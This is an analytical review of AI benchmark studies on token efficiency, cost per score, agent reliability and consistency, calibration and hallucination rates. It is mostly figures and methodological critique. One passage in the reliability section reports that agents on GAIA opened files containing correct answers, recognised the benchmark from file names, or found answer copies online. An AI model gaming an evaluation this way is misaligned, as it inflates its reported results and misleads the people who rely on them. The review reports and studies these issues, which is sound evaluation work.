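| HealthBench | +9.7 points | −49% | +0.9 points (not significant) |

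Reach rose on all six benchmarks. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the cyber tasks, it rose most for the harder problems, because the older models could already solve many of the easy ones. The solve rate rose on five benchmarks. It differs from outcome consistency, which Rabanser and colleagues found had improved little.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that recent progress came mainly from reach and solve rate, with less consistent gains in efficiency. The table supports this if they mean that reach and solve rate improved on more benchmarks than efficiency did. It cannot show that they improved by a larger amount, because a percentage point of reach is not directly comparable to a percentage of tokens saved. On HealthBench, for example, token use fell by half within ten months, which is a large gain, even though the solve rate hardly changed.

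Of the two benchmarks without a significant saving, Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence of a lag, because its estimate is close to zero and based on a hundred questions. The estimated saving on FrontierMath is 32%, but with only twelve problems, it could be real or due to chance. FrontierMath also has the largest gains in reach and solve rate, but newer models may have seen some of its public problems in training.

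HealthBench may understate gains in the solve rate. The researchers counted a medical answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median across all runs, so improving an answer already above that score would not raise the solve rate. The automated marking was also noisy. When two stronger models marked a sample of the same answers, the correlation between their scores was only 0.78.

Differences between the two companies' models could also affect the trends. In the main experiment, the oldest model is Anthropic's and the newest is OpenAI's, and the regression has no term for the developer. If one company's models tend to write more than the other's, part of that difference would look like a change over time. The effect is probably modest because the companies' releases alternate.

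### The composition effect

Comparing the average number of tokens per solved task can make a more efficient model look wasteful. Suppose an older model solves ten tasks with 100,000 tokens each. A newer model solves the same ten with 70,000 each and ten harder ones with 400,000 each. The newer model's average is 235,000 tokens, more than twice the older model's, although it uses 30% fewer tokens on every task both models solve. The average is higher because it includes the harder tasks, which is called a composition effect.

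The regression reduces this problem by allowing for the difficulty of each task. As a further check, McFadyen and colleagues repeated it using only tasks within the reach of every model:

| Benchmark | Tasks that all models could solve | Change in tokens, all reachable tasks | Change in tokens, common tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks | 27 of 71 | −75% | −60% |
| TerminalBench | 50 of 86 | −33% | −39% |
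| SWE-Bench Pro | 71 of 100 | −19% | −22% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39 of 100 | +7% (not significant) | −7% (not significant) |
| HealthBench | 22 of 100 | −49% | −37% |

Only four FrontierMath problems were common to all six models, too few for an estimate.

If the composition effect had been hiding large savings, they should have appeared on the common tasks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro do show slightly larger savings there, but the savings on the cyber tasks and HealthBench are smaller. For the cyber tasks, a likely reason is that the common tasks are the easiest. The interaction coefficient β₃ is positive for these tasks, which by the formula means that newer models saved more tokens on harder tasks. (The appendix to the study gives the opposite reading of the sign, but that would not fit the smaller saving on the easy common tasks.)

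On the common questions from Humanity's Last Exam, β₃ is negative and significant. Newer models apparently used fewer tokens on the easier questions and more on the harder ones, so the average hardly changed. That could be a sensible use of effort rather than a failure to become more efficient. But the estimate is based on only 39 questions, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that these interaction terms vary a lot with the choice of tasks.

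Even the shared tasks may not give a completely fair comparison, because the researchers counted tokens only in successful runs. If an old model solves a task in two runs out of ten, it may have happened to find a short route in those two. A new model that succeeds in all ten runs has its slower successes counted too, so its median token count may be higher even if it would usually finish sooner. This would make the newer models' token savings look smaller than they are.

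### The price of a fixed score and the cost of the best one

Using fewer tokens does not always lower the bill, as GPT-6 Astra's price rise showed. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes each model by a curve s(x), the score the model reaches when x dollars are spent. The inverse of the curve gives the spending needed to reach a chosen score. If the chosen score stays the same from year to year, a fall in that spending is a gain in efficiency. The cost of the best available score is harder to interpret because that score keeps rising.

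Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both trends in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They multiplied the number of tokens models used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest market prices, which they collected for April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how quickly price fell among models with the same score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

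| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The interval for software includes 1, so the data there are too limited to show a fall. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark.

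To estimate how much of the fall in price came from better technology, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year at a fixed score, or roughly 3-fold after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a newer estimate that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Adjusting for that also leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year, so most of the fall comes from better models and software.

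These gains are larger than the savings in output tokens that McFadyen and colleagues found on their main benchmarks. Where those savings are significant, they range from about 1.2-fold to 2-fold over ten months. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that cheaper tokens matter at least as much as shorter answers. Tokens are cheaper partly because small models can now do work that previously needed large ones.

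Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort could match that score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about 3-fold, equivalent to 5-fold a year. McFadyen and colleagues found no clear saving on FrontierMath, but the two results are compatible because the methods differ. Epoch AI included unsuccessful attempts and compared a new model at low effort with an old one at high effort, whereas McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at high effort and counted only successful runs.

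Both trends can hold at once, as in this made-up example:

| Model | Score | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, first year | 60% | 100,000 | $10 | $1.00 |
| Small model, second year | 60% | 75,000 | $2 | $0.15 |
| Best model, second year | 80% | 400,000 | $10 | $4.00 |

A user who is content with a score of 60% pays 85% less than a year earlier, while someone who always wants the best model pays four times as much. The second user could avoid the increase by settling for last year's level of ability, which now costs less.

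Higher spending can still account for part of the progress in headline scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond fell by nearly half among the models that offered the best value. The reduction was much smaller for mathematics and software. The GPQA result also depends on which models are included. Adjusting for price made no difference among the seven models that had set records, though seven is too few to be conclusive.

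The price of a given level of performance may also be falling more slowly in ordinary use than on benchmarks. Developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that such models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model that equals last year's best benchmark score may therefore not perform as well in ordinary use as the model that set it.

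### WeirdML

The two trends also appear together on *WeirdML*, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs for 17 unusual tasks. A model gets five submissions for each task, with feedback in between, and the best one counts. The cost per run covers all five.

Prices have fallen much faster on *WeirdML* than in the studies by Gundlach and colleagues and Epoch AI. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per run, and that a later open model matched its score for about $0.0014. Halving every two months would make a fixed score 64 times cheaper after a year. Part of the difference may come from starting the calculation when a model first reaches a given score. That model may be the only one available at that score, and it is often expensive.

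The best results have become more expensive. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that top models cost $2 to $8 per run by March 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about as well as its rivals without the same rise in cost, so some of the spending at the top may reflect how developers chose to build and price their models.

*Agentic WeirdML* tested how a larger computing budget affects the same model's performance. The models could use up to 20 million tokens per task to explore the data, train programs and test them before submitting, instead of writing code without seeing how it ran.

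| Model | Standard test | Cost per run | With a coding agent | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | $1.80 | 87.9% | $9.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | $2.60 | 88.3% | $5.30 |

The agents rarely set new records on individual tasks. Their average scores rose because they came close to the best known result on most tasks instead of only some. In this case, the extra spending mainly made performance more consistent. A developer that charges for both computation and reliability could improve one at the expense of the other, and a table that lists scores without costs would not show this tradeoff.

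### Costs compared with human labour

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the cost per task was probably growing even faster than the length of the tasks, so longer tasks would not fully account for the increase. Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, by the hours a person would need. Using a chart from METR, Ord estimated that OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 per human hour at its full horizon, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence, because the chart covered few models and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older one.

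A reply, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, used METR's records of individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. Successful runs on tasks near a model's time horizon cost about 3% as much as human labour, and this share had not risen across successive frontier models. When the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as human labour, the time horizon still doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no limit on cost.

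The two estimates differ mainly because Ord divided the budget limit per task by the length of a typical task. Some of the successes that raise a model's time horizon come from tasks much longer than the horizon, so the limit has to be high enough for those tasks. GPT-5, for example, needed a limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length had a median cost of $1.29.

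The reply has the better evidence about the trend because it uses the cost of actual runs and covers more models. Its figure of 3% is probably too low to estimate what an employer would pay. Models may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them, and half of all runs fail at the time horizon, so someone has to find the failures and redo the work. Including the cost of failed runs raised the estimates for o1 and o3 but changed most of the others little.

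### Large budgets and the remaining lag

People still use large budgets better than models do on at least one kind of research. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which a model and a human produce equal improvement. The model is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% gain in speed there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

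The models' horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. Repeat measurements showed that the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from picking out lucky results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR's setup wasted money on experiments, though METR thinks a more economical setup would not have changed the horizons dramatically. METR also notes that the gains are small compared with what people have already achieved on the problem.

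More recent models may do better. According to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, Claude Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance and doubles Opus 4.8's result on a test called Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task.

Whether efficiency has lagged therefore depends on the kind of efficiency. The price of an existing ability has fallen several-fold a year, and the latest models have become much better at learning from experience. The cost of software tasks has stayed low relative to human wages but has not clearly improved. The case for a lag is strongest for the cost of achieving record scores, which rose quickly until at least late 2025, and for the number of tokens models need to answer very hard academic questions.

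GPT-6 Astra needed far fewer tokens than its predecessor on coding tasks, so the lag in tokens may already be shrinking. This is weak evidence, though, because token use on software tasks was already falling in the institute's experiment. Repeating that experiment with the newest models on Humanity's Last Exam, and on many more than twelve FrontierMath problems, would show whether they also save tokens on the tasks where earlier models did not.

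## Repeated runs and altered conditions for AI agents

In its experiment, the UK institute found that newer models succeed more often than older ones on tasks they can solve at all. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University also repeated every task, but concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Both findings can be right because the two groups measured different things.

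### The tasks and the disturbances

The Princeton study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a database. On the benchmark GAIA, agents answered 165 questions by searching the web, reading files and combining what they found. People typically get more than 90% right. On tau-bench, agents dealt with a simulated airline customer and had to follow the airline's rules. They succeeded only if their bookings and refunds left the airline's database in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 of the 50 tau-bench tasks that had passed an outside check for errors.

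Agents tried each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. To test sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4o paraphrase each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. To test resistance to faults, they made tool calls fail at random with errors such as timeouts and server errors. They also renamed data fields and changed formats, for example changing a departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of its work for broken rules.

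### How the measures combine into one score

The study reports twelve measures and combines eight of them into a single reliability score:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency is the average of three measures of how similar an agent's outcomes, actions, and use of time and money are from run to run. Robustness is the average of the accuracy ratios for faults, changed formats and paraphrases. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, so calibration and discrimination count only through their effect on that score. On tau-bench, Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives 0.80 for consistency, 0.69 for predictability and 0.92 for robustness, for an overall score of 0.81. The formula excludes the two safety measures because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

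This score is hard to compare with accuracy. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2%, but reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.85. Even the worst agent scores 0.69, partly because it fails consistently, so a reliability line will look flat next to an accuracy line regardless of how the models change.

The predictability score also depends on accuracy, though Rabanser and colleagues intended it to be independent. A perfectly calibrated agent that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.75 if it gets half the tasks right and 0.84 if it gets 80% right, even though it is no better at telling its successes from its failures in the second case.

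### Moderate gains on tau-bench, few on GAIA

Across the 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate improvement in reliability on tau-bench and barely any on GAIA. Three of the models illustrate the difference. (The GAIA results don't name the agents, but the averages over both benchmarks identify these three.)

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
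|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | tau-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | tau-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | tau-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

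On tau-bench, more than four fifths of the rise in the reliability score from 0.70 to 0.89 came from predictability. On GAIA, predictability also rose a lot, but consistency fell. Another agent on GAIA had a reliability score of 0.82, higher than GPT-5.5's, even though its accuracy was only 25.7%.

According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's website, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. But GPT-5.5 scored higher than the standard GPT-5.2 in the table, so the comparison is presumably with GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, which the group also tested.

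Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench leaves agents little room to deviate, since only a few sequences of actions make sense. On the open web, a small difference early on can lead an agent to take different steps later. GAIA is also harder to run without leaking answers. Before publishing the final version, the group found that agents could open a file containing the correct answer, recognise the benchmark from file names, or find copies of the answers online. These leaks, which the final version closes, could have inflated consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer will be right every time.

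### Consistency across runs

Outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60. Assuming the measured solve rates are accurate, two new runs of the same task should have different outcomes (1 − C)/2 of the time, where C is the consistency score. That is 20% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 8% for the highest-scoring agent.

The earlier preprint used a faulty formula for this measure. It divided the variation between runs by the largest variation possible at the same solve rate, but corrected only the first quantity for small samples. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed results. Subtracting it from 1 gave a negative number, which the software replaced with 0. Four successes in five therefore scored the same as three in five, so the measure was just the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. The corrected formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the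 solve rate, and it gives 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three.

Kirgis, a member of the group, reported in March 2026 that outcome consistency was improving more slowly than accuracy. That comparison used the old formula, under which a model's consistency score did not rise when it improved from three successes in five runs to four.

Agents that fail consistently can still score highly on the corrected measure. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate GAIA agent, scored 0.84, the same as one of the two most accurate agents. An agent with an overall accuracy of P cannot score below (2P − 1)², which is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku but 0.07 for GPT-5.5. One way to correct for this is to measure how much of the distance from its minimum to 1 each agent covered. Claude 3 Haiku covered 64%, GPT-5.5 covered 57%, and the most accurate agent covered 76%. The most accurate agent was therefore somewhat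 steadier than Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, but GPT-5.5 was less steady, so progress was not uniform.

Agents were more consistent in the kinds of actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. It scored 0.61 for consistency in resource use, which means that measures such as cost and running time typically varied by about half their average, making budgeting difficult even when the agent succeeds.

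Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. Some of the newer models' inconsistency could also come from random sampling. The researchers turned it off where they could, but the reasoning models in the study, most of which are fairly recent, do not allow this and ran at their default settings.

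### Faults, formats and paraphrases

With faulty tools, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy on GAIA, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%. No agent's accuracy fell by more than 9% when formats changed.

The fault test was probably too easy. The nominal fault rate was 20% of calls, but in the published outline of the code, the test software retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls. In a task with twenty calls, the agent would have roughly a one-in-three chance of encountering any fault. Scores near the maximum therefore do not show that agents can cope with a tool that keeps failing.

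Paraphrasing the instructions reduced accuracy more. On GAIA, the ratio of accuracy with paraphrased instructions to accuracy with the original wording ranged from 0.66 to 1. One agent's accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53%. On tau-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Recent models have generally improved somewhat, and on GAIA the ratio rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.91 for GPT-5.5.

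The paraphrases themselves may account for some of the remaining loss. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, which removes the step of identifying the city. GPT-4o could also have accidentally made other questions harder, for example by dropping a detail. GAIA requires an exact match with the official answer, so even losing a formatting instruction could cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

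### Confidence and broken rules

Calibration improved much more clearly than discrimination. On GAIA, the calibration score (1 minus the calibration error) rose from 0.38 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.88 for GPT-5.5, while discrimination rose only from 0.73 to 0.76. The agent with the highest accuracy scored only 0.57 for discrimination, not much better than chance.

On tau-bench, discrimination did improve, from 0.41 (worse than chance) for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and about 0.72 for GPT-5.5. These figures are imprecise because there are only 26 tasks and the better agents fail few of them.

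The improvement in calibration on tau-bench may come entirely from higher accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku's calibration error was 67 percentage points, compared with 27 for GPT-5.2 and about 10 for GPT-5.5. All the agents were overconfident on this benchmark, so adding each agent's error to its accuracy gives its approximate average confidence, which is between 87% and 90% for all three. The newer models were about as confident as Claude 3 Haiku but succeeded more often, so their errors were smaller. On GAIA, lower confidence did contribute to the improvement. GPT-5.2 got only a third of the tasks right but had a calibration error of 19 points, so its average confidence cannot have been much above 50%.

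Models can also be underconfident. Kirgis found that GPT-5.4, which is not among the 15 models in the final study, reported 25% confidence on web search tasks where it succeeded 75% of the time. Earlier models had been overconfident at every level, and Kirgis suspects that the developer overcorrected after seeing this. In the final study, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. The calibration error counts both mistakes equally, although overconfidence lets errors through and underconfidence makes people check work that is probably fine.

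Compliance with rules improved the most. On tau-bench, Claude 3 Haiku committed no violations in 36% of cases, according to Princeton's page on the model, whereas GPT-5.2 committed none in 95%. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. GPT-4o judged whether the models broke rules, and it may have missed some violations or flagged false ones, but such errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference. The overall reliability score excludes safety measures like this one, so the finding that reliability has barely improved does not reflect this progress.

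### Rising solve rates and falling consistency

The Decoder's summary of the UK study, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, uses "reliability" to mean how often a model solves the same task. In the Princeton study, the word covers consistency, which can fall while the solve rate rises:

| Solve rate | At least one success in five tries | Five successes in five tries | Outcome consistency |
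|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 0.03% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| 80% | 99.97% | 33% | 0.36 |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 77% | 0.81 |

If a model's solve rate on a task rises from 20% to 50%, it has clearly improved, but its outcome consistency drops from 0.36 to 0. At 80% the score is back where it started. A task that used to be impossible for a model therefore usually lowers its consistency at first, and raises it again only once the model succeeds most of the time. (The middle columns assume independent tries.)

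The GAIA results by difficulty fit this explanation. As tasks got harder, some models became steadily less consistent and others steadily more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues had expected every model to be least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty. The results make sense if strong models go from nearly always succeeding on easy tasks to sometimes failing on hard ones, while weak models go from sometimes succeeding to nearly always failing.

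Pass@k is the best measure for work that someone checks, and pass^k is best for unattended work. Outcome consistency is useful where equal treatment matters, such as when two customers make identical refund claims. It also helps with debugging, because a failure that recurs every time is easier to find and avoid. But consistency alone cannot show whether a model has improved.

The studies also differ in other ways that would make the UK results look better. McFadyen and colleagues gave models millions of tokens, counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, and measured solve rates only on tasks that the model had solved at least twice. Rabanser and colleagues counted only the final result, included tasks that the model never solved, and stopped each run after ten minutes on GAIA or five on tau-bench. A slow model close to the time limit might pass or fail depending on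 how busy the developer's servers were. Rabanser and colleagues also used the older of OpenAI's two interfaces, which does not pass a model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping that reasoning and summarizing long histories tripled one OpenAI model's score.

The two studies' measurements don't contradict each other. The UK study gives good evidence that models solve hard tasks more often when they have ample resources and someone to recognise the right answer. The Princeton study shows that in mid-2026 models' results still varied from run to run under tighter conditions. Its evidence of stagnation is weaker, because both its formula and its settings could hide progress. Running the newest models on the same tests and publishing the solve rate for every task would resolve much of the uncertainty.

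### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately because a capable model is guaranteed to be reliable only if it is always right. Such a model would be perfectly consistent, and perfectly calibrated if it always stated full confidence. But current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and researchers will keep making harder benchmarks. Two models with the same accuracy can also fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on a different set each time.

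Their data support the second point. Two GAIA agents with accuracies of 33.2% and 34.4% had reliability scores of 0.72 and 0.79. The argument about harder benchmarks is less convincing, because most users do not move on to harder tasks whenever researchers do. An airline that wants an agent to process refunds will still want that next year. GPT-6.2 Astra had already come close to the limit on the simple questions of Humanity's First Exam. The objection may therefore be right about any fixed set of tasks in the long run, while the reply is right about tasks that models have only just begun to solve.

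Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A person who asks for ideas wants different suggestions each time, and an agent that explores several approaches may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and advise users to weight the measures to suit their purpose or leave some out. They also say that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures can be good enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable for an agent that acts alone.

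### First attempts in chip design

*Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between a model's best attempt and its typical one in chip design. It tested 32 models on 202 tasks in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, with five attempts at each task. A design scored 0 if it contained syntax errors, could not be turned into a circuit or failed a simulation. Otherwise, its score depended on how its size and speed compared with those of an expert's design, with a small penalty for extra warnings. A score of 100 meant the design was at least as good as the expert's overall.

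The best of five attempts beat the average attempt by 3.7 to 22.1 points, depending on the model. The top model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 85.1 with its best attempts and 78.5 on average. Models with nearly equal best-of-five scores can have very different averages. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored 81.3 and 81.2 with their best attempts, but averaged 77.5 and 70.0.

Fu and colleagues write that the gap "does not diminish". Even the best models do still have one, but their own results show that it has become smaller in successive releases:

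| Model | Best of five | Average attempt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 50.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 60.5 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7 | 67.5 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 71.6 | 62.4 | 9.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 78.2 | 71.0 | 7.2 |

Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the best-of-five score rose by 4.2 points, while the average score across attempts rose by 12.9. Most of that progress was in consistency, and a comparison of best attempts would not have shown it. Claude Sonnet hardly changed on either measure from version 3.5 to 4.5, then improved on both with 4.6. Both sets of tasks are public, so newer models may have seen solutions in training, which would also improve their first attempts.

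Fu and colleagues care about first attempts because chip design has many stages. If a model produces five candidates at each of four stages and pursues every combination, it ends up with 625 designs. But where a tool can test the candidates at each stage, an engineer can keep only the best one and needs just 20 attempts, so the figure of 625 somewhat overstates the difficulty. The study also prompted models only once per attempt and gave them no chance to correct errors that the design software reported. A model that can use such reports might need even fewer attempts.

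## Measurements of confidence and abstention

On tau-bench, newer agents were better calibrated than older ones mostly because they succeeded more often, while their average confidence hardly changed. Calibration on exam-style tests can also improve just because models get more answers right, but these tests have far more questions, and a program can mark the short answers. Some ask a model how sure it is, and others record whether it declines to answer.

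### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The leaderboard of *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a calibration error beside nearly every model's accuracy. This is a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins. It gives large gaps more weight than the plain average that the Princeton study used, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

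The first models tested had accuracy below 10% and errors above 80 points. The leaderboard now lists 22 models with accuracy below 9%, and their errors range from 69 to 89 points. Six models have accuracy above 40% and a published error, and their errors range from 20 to 51 points.

Rising accuracy alone could have produced much of that fall. A model that states 90% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 85 points when its accuracy is 5%, and 40 points when its accuracy is 50%.

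The published figures allow a rough check on whether this happened. For a model that is overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus the average gap. The average gap cannot exceed the root-mean-square error, and it cannot be smaller than that error squared (with both written as fractions of 1). These two limits give a range for each model's average confidence:

| Position by accuracy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence must lie between |
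|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 | 70% and 94% |
| 2 | 46.5% | 20 | 51% and 67% |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 | 72% and 97% |
| 20 | 20.3% | 34 | 32% and 54% |
| 34 | 8.6% | 83 | 78% and 92% |
| 55 | 2.7% | 89 | 82% and 92% |

The most accurate model has a calibration error 44 points lower than the model in 34th place and accuracy 46 points higher, so it may have been just as confident. The model in second place must have stated lower confidence than either of the two weakest models in the table, so its calibration improved for a better reason than higher accuracy alone. The model in 20th place stated even lower confidence despite getting only a fifth of the questions right, so modest confidence doesn't require high accuracy.

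As on Humanity's First Exam, the choice of questions also makes the early models look worse. Human reviewers considered a contributor's question only after several leading models had answered it incorrectly. A model that is right on 90% of ordinary questions when it states 90% confidence would look far too confident on a set made up of questions it had failed.

### How wrong answer keys distort calibration

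Wrong official answers can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Measured calibration on tau-bench improved when Rabanser and colleagues dropped its 24 faulty tasks. For example, a hypothetical agent that handles 45 of the 50 tasks correctly and states 90% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated. If the faulty tasks cause 11 of those 45 to count as failures, measured accuracy falls to 68% and the agent appears overconfident by 22 points. On the 26 sound tasks alone, the gap would be close to zero.

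These recording errors also lower the discrimination score. If the agent had instead given 100% confidence to all its real successes and 0% to its five real failures, its discrimination should be 1. But 11 of the 16 recorded failures were actually successes and would carry the same 100% confidence as the recorded successes, so even this fully accurate self-assessment would score only 0.66.

Errors in an answer key can make calibration appear to lag more as models get better, because a model that knows more answers has more correct answers marked wrong. If 30% of all the answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* were wrong, a deliberately high guess that applies one estimate for chemistry and biology to the whole test, the top model's true accuracy would be about 78% instead of 55%. That would explain 23 points of its overconfidence. For the model with 8.6% accuracy, the correction would be less than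 4 points. The Center for AI Safety released a corrected version of the test in September 2026, but it also swapped easy questions for harder ones, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of the key.

### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that this kind of grading is partly why models make confident false statements.

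The argument is easy to derive. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − c(1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0, a model with probability p of being correct should answer when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, it should answer every question, however little it knows. With a penalty of 1 it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, with a penalty of 3 when more than 75% sure, and with a penalty of 9 when more than 90% sure. A penalty of one third makes a blind guess among four options break even on average.

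This is a better explanation of why models guess instead of abstaining than of why they are overconfident. A model can guess at every question and still report an accurate confidence of only 20%. But training that rewards only correct answers does not reward accurate confidence estimates either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add other causes. OpenAI's GPT-4 report found that training on human ratings worsened calibration. Models trained to follow instructions are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. If these accounts are right, more capable models will not become well calibrated unless developers train for it.

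### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies such a penalty to 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so c = 1 and the threshold is 50%. A model that declines every question scores zero.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

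hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator leaves out correct answers. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The 72.6% applies only to the 32.8% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave false answers to about 24% of all questions.

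| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | About 57% |

(The figures for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The shares of wrong answers follow from the other figures.)

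Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, correct and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net score, which applies a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, stayed the same. Answering some extra questions and getting half of them right would have the same effect. For a user to whom a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.1 would be the worse model, scoring −4.2 points against −0.6 for Fable 5.

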